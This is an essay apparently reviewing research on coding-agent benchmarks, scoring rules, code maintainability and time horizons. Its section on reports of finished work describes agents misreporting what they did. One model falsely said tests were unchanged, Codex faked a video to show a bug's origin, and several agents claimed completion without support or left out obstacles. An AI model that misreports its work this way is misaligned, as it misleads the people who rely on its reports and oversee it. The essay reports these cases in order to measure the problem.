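Suppose an assignment has *k* requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability *p*. The probability that it meets all of them is *p*ᵏ. With ten requirements and a 90% chance of meeting each, the agent completes the whole assignment in about 35% of its attempts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

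| Chance of meeting each requirement | All 5 met | All 10 met | All 20 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The table shows why an agent can have a respectable average but a very low completion rate, and why completion can rise quickly once the average is high. If an agent improves from 90% to 99% on each requirement, its average rises by only 9 points, but its completion rate on assignments with ten requirements rises from 35% to 90%.

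Grading errors compound in the same way. If 5% of requirements had a test that no valid solution could pass, about 40% of ten-requirement assignments would be impossible to complete. OpenAI's audits found enough overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro to make this a concern for any benchmark of long assignments.

In practice, failures are not independent. A single cause can make an agent miss several requirements. If the billing agent misreads how the service stores customers' accounts, it may get the tax rates, the exemptions and the filing wrong together. An agent that never follows up with a colleague misses everything that only that colleague knew. Failures also cluster because some assignments are harder than others. If an agent meets 99% of the requirements in easy assignments and 81% in hard ones, with equal numbers of each, it still averages 90%, but it completes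 51% of ten-requirement assignments rather than the 35% expected if failures were independent.

Other patterns lower the completion rate. Two requirements can conflict, so that the code for one breaks the other, or one requirement can be much harder than the rest. With nine requirements at 96% and one at 36%, the average is again 90%, but the agent completes only 25% of its attempts if the requirements fail independently. The average alone doesn't determine the completion rate. With an average of 90% over ten requirements, the rate can be anywhere from 0%, if every attempt misses exactly one requirement, to 90%, if one attempt in ten fails every requirement and the others pass them all.

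SWE-CoWork's results fit the case of a few hard requirements fairly well. Opus 5.5 reported about eight requirements per assignment as done, so the assignments must have contained at least that many on average. With eight independent requirements and GPT-6 Astra's test scores used as *p*, supplying the complete specification should have raised completion from about 2.5% to 15%. With twelve, it should have raised completion from 0.4% to 6%. The actual rate was 8% both with and without the complete specification. Plausibly, the specification helped with requirements the agent could implement once it knew them, but most assignments still contained something it could not get right.

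### When partial work has value

For the billing task, all-or-nothing scoring is close to the standard the company would apply if nobody checked the work. A service that meets nine of the ten requirements will still send wrong invoices, and the company may not find out until a customer or a tax office complains. All-or-nothing scoring also makes sense when the parts are useless separately. *CrossSWE* (2026) tests changes that span several repositories, where changing only one of them does not produce the required behaviour. The same scoring makes sense for actions that no amount of other good work can offset, which is the reasoning behind FrontierCode's blockers.

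A model can score well under a strict rule. *ORGWorld* (2026) applies one to 56 simulated nine-hour workdays of company office work rather than programming. An agent solves a day only if it meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. SWE-CoWork's 8% may already be out of date, because its two leaders were not the newest models from their companies.

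When a developer will review the result anyway, the strict rule can hide most of what the agent contributed. If the only fault in the billing patch is that European invoices lack a tax registration, someone who knows the service could probably add it in minutes, but the patch would score zero, the same as if the agent had written nothing. Similarly, none of the passing patches in METR's first study was ready to merge, but most of the work on them was done.

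The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks best. In the benchmark of evolving requirements, when requirements arrived in steps and corrections were allowed, GPT-6 Astra completed 44 of the 61 tasks, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 43 each. But DeepSeek satisfied 86.5% of the requirement groups, Kimi 84.6% and GPT-6 Astra 82.2%. One extra completion is not a meaningful lead, so a team that reviews everything might reasonably prefer DeepSeek or Kimi.

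Scoring by the share of requirements met treats a missing label and a wrong tax rate as equally serious. For reviewed code, the time a person needs to finish the work would be a better measure. That includes the time spent finding what is missing, which depends heavily on whether the agent reports its work accurately.

### Reports of finished work

In its handover notes for SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as completed, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. The other 69% passed, which is not much higher than the 63.8% of fail-to-pass tests the model passed overall. Tests and requirements are different units, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a reviewer would learn little from the model reporting a requirement as completed. Some of the 255 may be valid work that an overly strict test rejected, but that is unlikely to explain most of them.

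Wrong reports can come from a failure to check. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which Opus 5.5 took over a coding exercise that was about to be released. A senior engineer had reported fixing the worked answers shown to students but had not mentioned that the commit also edited the test file, where one check now accepted either of two answers. Opus ran the tests and noticed the loose check, but it did not open the commit log. It then told the person in charge of the release, "Neither the tests nor solution.py were changed". Opus would have passed if it had reported the edit or undone it.

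Other cases are harder to attribute to carelessness. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu recounts asking OpenAI's Codex in 2025 to find the commit that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex produced a video that seemed to show the feature working before one commit and failing after it. Luu tried the same steps by hand and discovered that Codex had made the video in an artificial browser environment built to fake the result. The next commit Codex named was the right one, and Luu still considered the exercise a huge time saver, though that verdict depended on Luu being suspicious and willing to check.

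False reports appear in benchmarks of other kinds of work too. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and modify other agents. The recurring failures included unsupported claims of completion and code that looked complete but did little when it ran. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, presents a Microsoft benchmark of business tasks that grades the records an agent leaves behind, regardless of what the agent says. It also repeats each task 20 times. Like a long assignment, this is demanding because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

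*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that sorting out a false report took a median of 5.6 minutes of response and execution time, and an average of 12.7, across 286 cases with recorded times. One case in ten took more than half an hour. The median case needed three messages from the user. In one case, a user asked why a list of 6 pending items had grown to 14, and the agent recounted and corrected the figure to 10. The recorded times exclude the period before anyone noticed the problem, when other people may already have relied on the report.

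Newer models are not reliably better on this point, even when they behave better in other ways. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. At least some incomplete reporting therefore depends on the harness's instructions, much as METR suspected of the missing tests and documentation in its first study.

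## Experiments in which agents extend earlier code

Benchmarks normally discard an agent's code after grading it, so they can't measure how hard that code would be to change later. In several 2026 experiments, researchers kept the code and had an agent work on it again. Two of these studies gave agents the same task on code written by agents and code written by people. The agents succeeded about 5.5 percentage points less often on the agent-written code. Most of that difference seems to come from earlier work that is wrong or unfinished. Untidy code may make later work less efficient, but there is little evidence so far that it makes agents fail.

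### One program, extended step by step

For *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 programming problems and divided each into three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, the agent works in a new session with the existing program and a further specification, but no record of the earlier conversation.

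In a problem called `code_search`, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and later ones add searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that ties its search code closely to Python will have to rewrite much more than one that keeps each language separate. The specifications describe only what the program must do when run, so the agent decides how to structure the code.

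The tests are hidden and come in four groups. Core tests check behaviour that the specification states or shows, functionality tests check that behaviour exhaustively, and error tests check how the program handles failures. Regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues use them to calculate three solve rates:

- The core rate is the share of checkpoints at which the program passes the core tests.
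- The isolated rate is the share at which it passes every test written for that checkpoint.
- The strict rate is the share at which it also passes every test from the earlier checkpoints.

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page shows these rates for 34 runs, including the following:

| Model and effort setting | Core | Isolated | Strict | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
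| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 71.9% | 27.6% | 12.8% | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% | $3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% | $3.84 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 57.7% | 17.3% | 9.2% | $2.53 |

At medium effort, Opus 5.5 passed the core tests at 145 of the 196 checkpoints (74.0%), all of the checkpoint's own tests at 58 (29.6%), and the tests from earlier checkpoints as well at 28 (14.3%). The first drop measures incompleteness within a step, where the program performs its main function but mishandles some edge case or error. The second drop measures how such faults accumulate. It is smaller in percentage points but similar in proportion, because about half of the 58 checkpoints fail once the earlier tests count.

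Failures can accumulate even if the agent never breaks working code. If it misses an edge case at the first checkpoint and never fixes it, the program fails the strict standard at every later checkpoint, even if all the later work is perfect. The strict rate counts this the same as a feature that worked and then stopped working.

Progress on the strict rate has been slow. GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate in the paper, at 29 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra now leads the leaderboard with 32, but the difference is well within the range of chance. The best core rate rose from 67.3% to 74.0%. The leaderboard does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

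The scores are low partly because Orlanski and colleagues removed any problem that leading agents could solve in a single attempt, and because agents have to infer unstated edge cases from the specification. They reviewed every problem to confirm it was solvable in principle, but have no results from human programmers. A competent person working from the same specifications would presumably miss some of these edge cases too.

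### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their measure of erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. For simple code, this is one more than the number of points at which the program makes a decision. This invented function has three such points:

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    if order.country != "CH":     # decision 1
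        return 20
    for item in order.items:      # decision 2
        if item.fragile:          # decision 3
            return 12
    return 5
```

Its complexity is therefore 4. If *C* is a function's complexity and *L* is its number of lines, then

mass = *C* × √*L*,

erosion = total mass of functions with *C* above 10 / total mass of all functions.

The example has seven lines, so its mass is 4 × √7, or about 10.6. It adds nothing to the numerator because its complexity is below the cutoff. Erosion therefore rises when an agent keeps adding branches to a few large functions.

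That happened when Claude Opus 4.7 worked on `forge`, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the program's `main()` function grew from 38 lines with a complexity of 13 to 240 lines with a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced Python's standard code for reading command-line options with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. The function's mass, which is its complexity times the square root of its line count, rose from about 80 to about 1,425.

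The effect on erosion depends on the rest of the program. Suppose the program started with ten other functions, each with nine lines and a complexity of 3. Each would have a mass of 9, so erosion would be 80 / (80 + 90), or 47%. If the program had 40 such functions by the end, erosion would be 1,425 / (1,425 + 360), or 80%.

Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other code. A needless check for an empty list is one such pattern.

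Agents' code looks worse than people's by both measures. Its average erosion was 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, and its average verbosity was 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is rough, because the agents wrote new programs in a few large steps, while the human figures come from commits sampled across the histories of maintained projects.

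High scores also don't always mean bad engineering. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Conversely, a maintainer would object to the comma patch described earlier, even though it adds no erosion because the function it changes has a complexity of 1.

### Whether the measures predict failure

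Orlanski and colleagues found almost no sign that agents do worse at the checkpoint after a high erosion score, as they should if erosion makes a program harder to extend. The correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
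|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Total lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Program size predicts both failure and cost better than any of the measures of untidiness. Even this result is hard to interpret, because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, which may also be the hardest.

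Orlanski and colleagues got more direct evidence by telling three models to avoid wasteful patterns and oversized functions. For GPT-5.5, the prompt cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the strict rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. For GPT-5.4, erosion fell from 0.51 to 0.28 and the strict rate from 10.7% to 9.2%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 and the strict rate did not change. Tidier code did not bring better results, though the prompt may have hurt results in other ways. For example, it discouraged "extra defensive checks", and an agent that took this too far could have left out error handling that the hidden tests required.

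The effort settings for Opus 5.5 show a similar pattern. Compared with the medium setting, the extra-high setting lowered erosion from 0.700 to 0.495 and cost four times as much, but all three solve rates were slightly lower, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

On average, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The agents' earlier code could have caused this, but so could harder specifications at later checkpoints, so these results don't show whether agents' code is hard to build on. To find out, researchers need to run the same later task on different versions of the earlier code.

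### CodeThread's comparison of agents' and people's code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, made such a comparison with a method called CodeThread. It turns an ordinary task from an issue-resolution benchmark into two steps:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent writes them again from a description of what they should do.
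2. An agent resolves the original issue twice, once on the code that the first agent rewrote and once on the human original.

The rewritten code must pass all the tests that the human original passed and must not already resolve the issue. Both versions are therefore equally correct as measured by these tests.

Patel and colleagues ran this comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on tasks from four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 model-benchmark pairings, the model resolved fewer issues on agent-written code. The largest gap was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the other gaps are based on very little data. On one benchmark, the four models had only 16 tasks in common, so a 12.5-point gap there is a difference of two tasks.

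The published results imply an average gap of about 5.5 points, weighted by the number of tasks. The gap was essentially zero for GPT-5, nearly 10 points for GLM 4.7, and about 6 points for each of the other two models. Across all models and tasks, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases. In 64.3% of these, only the attempt on human code succeeded, which is too uneven a split to be chance.

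Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which version would succeed in those cases. Four standard measures of the first-step code's complexity and length had no detectable predictive value. But when a judge model had marked a change in how the agent's code validated its inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

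An invented example shows how a change of this kind can escape the tests:

```python
# Written by a person: a missing setting causes an error
timeout = settings.timeout

# Written by an agent: a missing setting becomes None
timeout = getattr(settings, "timeout", None)
```

Both lines behave the same when the setting exists, so both versions pass if no test covers a missing setting. A later task might need the program to report the missing setting. An agent that assumed an error would already occur could then write a fix that works only on the human version.

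This explains only part of the gap. A judge model traced the failing test to such a change in 20.6% of the cases it examined, and the full set of features predicted the outcomes only weakly. The analysis also does not rule out a moderate effect of cyclomatic complexity in the first step, in either direction, because the interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 1.61.

The comparison may also favour human code slightly. The projects' developers wrote the tests for the second step to suit the human version, and the models may have seen that version in training.

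### SWE-Maintain's comparison of two histories

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents' mistakes carry over as well. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The median change edits 17 lines in one file.

An agent performs the second and third tasks of each sequence twice, once starting from the changes the project's developers made and once from its own earlier changes. The task, model, harness and hidden tests are the same in both runs, and every task starts in a fresh session. Pan and colleagues confirmed that the developers' changes pass all the accumulated tests, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete.

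The experiment included 1,996 pairs of runs, using five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier changes, and they did worse in all ten combinations of system and model. When all the earlier tests had to pass too, success fell by 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%.

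Random variation does not explain these gaps. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

The results depend heavily on whether the inherited code still passed the earlier tests. In the table below, negative numbers mean agents did worse on their own code, and brackets give 95% intervals.

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | New task alone | New task and all earlier tests |
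|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 [−7.2, −4.1] | −14.0 [−16.1, −11.9] |
| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | −7.6 [−9.7, −5.6] | −21.9 [−24.5, −19.3] |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | −1.4 [−4.0, +1.1] | +2.3 [−0.9, +5.5] |
| All earlier tests pass and the new task is not already solved | 619 | −1.1 [−3.8, +1.6] | +2.7 [−0.5, +6.1] |

Of the inherited codebases, 68% already failed some earlier tests. Agents almost never repaired these failures, and only 1.9% of the runs that started from such code ended with every test passing. However, the agents had no access to the earlier tests. In an ordinary project, the test suite would usually include those tests, and an agent that ran it would see the failures.

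The 68% also overstates how many projects agents broke, because in 28% of the failing cases the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. On average, agents completed about 43% of the first tasks, so the other 57% of the codebases entered the second task with failing tests. A stronger model would finish more of the early tasks and pass on fewer failures. Much of the harm from agents' earlier work therefore comes from ordinary benchmark failures that carry over into later tasks.

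Inherited failures can still make the next task harder. In a library that reads patches, Claude Code had to add a function that accepts a patch as a single piece of text. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text too. The agent passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty line splitting and failed again.

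### Unnoticed breakage and untidy code

In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the remaining disadvantage from zero when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the new task was not already solved. This result complicates the complaint, often made by developers, that agents write bloated, disorganised code that will be hard to build on. Pan and colleagues conclude that protecting later work requires keeping earlier tests passing, "not reviewing agent code for style or structural drift".

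The data don't fully support that advice. The reported result excludes a disadvantage larger than half a point, but only on the stricter measure, which includes the earlier tests. For the new task alone, the interval allows a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points. The cases with passing code are also a selected group with easier tasks. Starting from the developers' code, agents met the stricter standard 54% of the time in these cases, compared with 24% in the cases with inherited failures. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026) point out in *Everything but the Software* that nobody repaired a random selection of the failing code, so the comparison can't show how much a repair would help.

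CodeThread also seems to contradict it, because its agents did worse even though the rewritten code had passed all the existing tests. One likely reason is that the second task in CodeThread always involves functions an agent has just rewritten, whereas the earlier changes in SWE-Maintain were small, and 55 of the 200 later tasks had no functional connection to them.

The two studies agree more on why later tasks fail. In both, the clearest cause is earlier code that behaves differently from what the next task needs, and neither found that standard measures of complexity or size explain much. Pan and colleagues measured six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and how far they strayed from the files the developers had edited. None of these predicted the 36 cases in which an agent succeeded on the developers' code but failed on its own passing code. Simpler code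 was associated with more cases in which an agent failed on the developers' code but succeeded on its own, but with 24 such comparisons in all, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance.

In one of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developer had defined some old names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced only the lines that the task used. The agent's code passed the tests for the first two tasks, but later code in the project relied on the old names, so eight of the ten tests for the third task failed. The failure is partly a result of the method, since anyone adding the later code to the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing names at once. No test available at the time would have prevented the failure, but a reviewer could have done so by asking whether the fix covered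 the whole file.

Tests can also miss a fault that is obvious to a user. Servera Bondroit had a group of agents build an application for managing home renovations. After five days, the agents had completed 47 issues and the checks were passing, but Servera Bondroit could not sign in.

### Clean and messy versions of the same project

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain compare code by different authors, which differs in many ways besides tidiness. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, varied tidiness directly. They work at SonarSource, which sells a tool that detects untidy code. Agents made messier versions of three clean projects, by merging functions and duplicating logic, and cleaner versions of three messy ones. The two versions of each project had to behave the same way.

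Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks, ten times on each version. On average it passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean code and 92.1% on the messy code, which is no real difference. With pass rates that high, the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

The agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens on clean code (tokens are the units of text by which providers charge) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The reduction in tokens is modest and uncertain. On six control tasks, which involved parts of the code that were the same in both versions, the agent used 3.8% more input tokens in the clean version. Results also varied widely between tasks. On one task, where the clean version replaced two very large functions with named helpers, the agent used 35% fewer tokens. In another project, the clean-up left the central logic as it was and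 spread the surrounding code over more functions, and the agent used 8% more tokens.

Untidy code may hinder weaker models more than stronger ones. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reorganised existing code that scored either well or poorly on CodeHealth, a commercial measure of maintainability. A Qwen model kept the tests passing for 80.7% of the healthy files and 72.2% of the unhealthy ones, and a GPT model did so for 64.1% and 53.0%. Claude Sonnet did so for 86.8% and 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The healthy and unhealthy files were different programs, so the unhealthy ones may have been harder to reorganise for other reasons.

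Reviewing untidy code seems to take more tokens as well. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had agents review and fix 465 pull requests that other agents had written. Each additional point of CodeHealth, on a scale from 1 to 10, was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model, which adds up to about 22% to 35% fewer for a typical healthy pull request than for a typical unhealthy one. The association disappeared when the researchers accounted for file size, so agents may use fewer tokens on healthier code mainly because they have less of it to read. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, which sells the measure.

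These results fit the correlations in SlopCodeBench, where size and complexity predicted cost better than they predicted failure. A company that pays by the token may save money by keeping its code tidy, even if its agents can work with untidy code.

### What short sequences leave open

In the longest of these experiments, Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, both of Microsoft, had three models build a small Python package by adding ten features one at a time. They tested each model under five ways of working, with 21 runs of each combination. Only one of the 315 runs ended with an unfixed regression. The main failures were features the agents had never built properly.

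When agents stopped after every feature to clean up the code, they removed the most complex functions, but the final program met only 1.19 points more of the requirements than with longer feature sessions. Working this way also cost roughly twice as much as building the features alone. When later given a change request it had not seen before, Gemini completed it in 8 of 21 runs after regular clean-ups, and in 16 of 21 when an agent had reviewed the code without editing it.

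The package was too easy to be a strong test of cleaning up, because the longer sessions already met about 97% of the requirements. But the experiment shows that an agent can make ten successive changes without steady decay. The procedure may have helped, because later sessions could not alter accepted tests and the system undid unsuccessful changes. SlopCodeBench's basic set-up has no such safeguards. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin did not run a version without them, so it is unknown how much they helped.

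Ten changes are still very few compared with the number made over the life of a software project. In SWE-Maintain, the gap on the new task was 4.0 points after one inherited change and 7.2 after two. It might keep growing, or level off once most of the sequences contain a failure. Untidy code could also take more than ten changes to cause harm. An extra hundred lines hardly matter in a program that an agent can read in full, but after years of such additions, the agent might be unable to find everything that a change affects.

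All of these experiments also leave the later work to an agent. Patel and colleagues did not test how well people extend agents' code, because that would have required many developers. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite an earlier controlled experiment in which developers extended code by hand. The resulting code was about equally healthy whether or not the original author had used an AI assistant. According to Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, however, those assistants dated from late 2024, when people still wrote or checked much more of the code themselves.

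## Time horizons and the effect of messy tasks

Most results so far give the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes, which does not show how large a job it can take on. A 50% time horizon measures this by how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. On tasks with precise instructions and automatic scoring, the longest horizon grew from 110 minutes in spring 2025 to about a working week in November 2026. Horizons for work that a maintainer or employer would accept are much shorter, and it is unclear whether they are growing as fast.

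### How METR measures a horizon

METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that limits the influence of very slow ones.
2. Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program determines whether it succeeded.
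3. The researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the task's length, *h* the agent's horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, the predicted success rate is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*).

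When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, *x* is zero and *p* is 50%. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. The paper's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a *β* of 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

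A horizon measures task length by how long people take, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every task at the horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

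The paper's 170 tasks came from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. To measure older models, METR also wrote 66 tasks that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The longer tasks include writing a script to convert data between formats (56 minutes) and greatly speeding up a program that simulates financial trades (eight hours).

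All the tasks are self-contained. Neither the people METR hires nor the agent has seen the code before, so a task that depended on knowing a project's history would mostly measure that knowledge. Automatic scoring keeps the work affordable, because evaluating one model now takes about a thousand runs. But it restricts the form of the answer and leaves little room for judgement about what a good solution is.

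Across 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the rate of growth will be about right.

### Sixteen kinds of messiness

The same paper contains an early attempt to measure how much this tidiness matters. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to be common in real work and to make it harder for agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of these features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and the number of features became the task's messiness score. The features include the following:

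| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | A solution can meet every stated condition and still be useless, like an accurate language model that takes a minute to produce each token |
| No means of checking | The task provides no way for the agent to check its answer along the way |
| Information seeking | The agent has to discover facts it could not have known beforehand, such as how an unfamiliar system behaves |
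| Changing environment | The situation changes even if the agent does nothing |
| Irreversible mistakes | An early error can permanently lower the best achievable score |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must work with others or manage several processes at once |

Implicit requirements come closest to capturing the difference between proof-of-concept and production-complete work. For example, someone who asks for a bug fix seldom adds that it should use the project's existing helper functions.

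Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Each additional messy feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points (*b* = −0.081), and the messiness score explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (*R*² = 0.251). With a *β* of 0.6, success near the 50% mark falls by about 15 points for each doubling of length. One more messy feature therefore lowers success about as much as making the task nearly one and a half times as long.

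Within the range of these tasks, messiness lowered agents' performance but did not noticeably slow their progress. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

The tasks cover a narrow range of messiness, with an average score of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks with average messiness, extending their straight line predicts a success rate of 43% at a score of 9 and an impossible rate below zero at 15. The true relationship must bend somewhere, but the data include no tasks messy enough to show where. The data also cannot show how quickly agents are improving on much messier tasks, because even the "messier" half of the tasks is messy only by the standards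 of a tidy benchmark.

Some of the 16 features were almost entirely absent from the tasks. One of these is scoring that is not purely automatic. All the tasks were scored automatically, so the analysis provides essentially no evidence about work that a person has to judge. It also weights every feature equally, although a missing specification could matter far more than a limited number of queries.

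Kwa and colleagues also note that their data may overstate the link between messiness and failure, because they chose features that they thought current models would struggle with. The link may be weaker for much later models. An experiment with one task, finding a fact in a folder of research documents, shows how hard such effects are to predict. The researchers replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report by the name in the instructions, which did not match the name in the files, and then guessed.

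### Issues from METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on real work that nobody had tidied up. They took five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories and split one in two, making six tasks. The repository's maintainers graded the patches as they would pull requests. A patch scored 1 if they could merge it as is, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. Outside contractors attempted four of the tasks.

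| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Average score of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that crashes | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to 10 files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and not all of their patches were ready to merge. On the two tasks that no contractor attempted, all three agents scored zero.

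These times give very different predictions for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes on the main suite. With a *β* of 0.6, o1 should succeed on about 80% of attempts at the four tasks if the maintainers' times are used as the measure of length, and on about 33% if the contractors' times are used. Its average score was 0.43, closer to the prediction from the contractors' times. Kwa and colleagues likewise conclude that horizons correspond better to the work of someone new to a project than to that of someone who knows it well.

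This matters to a company deciding what to delegate, because its own staff would otherwise do the work. If the 5-to-18-fold ratio held for longer tasks, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between one and three hours of a maintainer's time. The ratio probably shrinks as tasks get longer, since a newcomer has to learn the codebase only once. Maintainers also spent an average of 3.5 minutes grading each of the agent's attempts, so delegating a five-minute issue would save little even when the agent succeeded.

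Six tasks and three models from 2024 are weak evidence for any particular ratio. The agents' performance on individual tasks also varied in ways that neither the contractors' nor the maintainers' times explain. No agent completed the comments task in about 30 attempts, though it was the simplest task for the maintainers. According to Kwa and colleagues, the contractors often did not know the tools, while the agents knew them but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

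### When only part of the passing work is acceptable

A horizon also depends on what counts as success. Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon by automatic scoring, the slope *β* is 0.6, and reviewers would accept 70% of its passing work at every task length. The slope and the constant 70% are assumptions, although the paper's 80% horizons suggest that the slope is realistic. The agent's chance of producing acceptable work is then 0.7 × *p*, where *p* is its chance of passing automatic scoring. This reaches 50% when *p* is 0.5 / 0.7, or 71.4%, which corresponds to tasks of about 21 minutes. The agent's horizon is therefore about 2.9 times shorter under the stricter standard.

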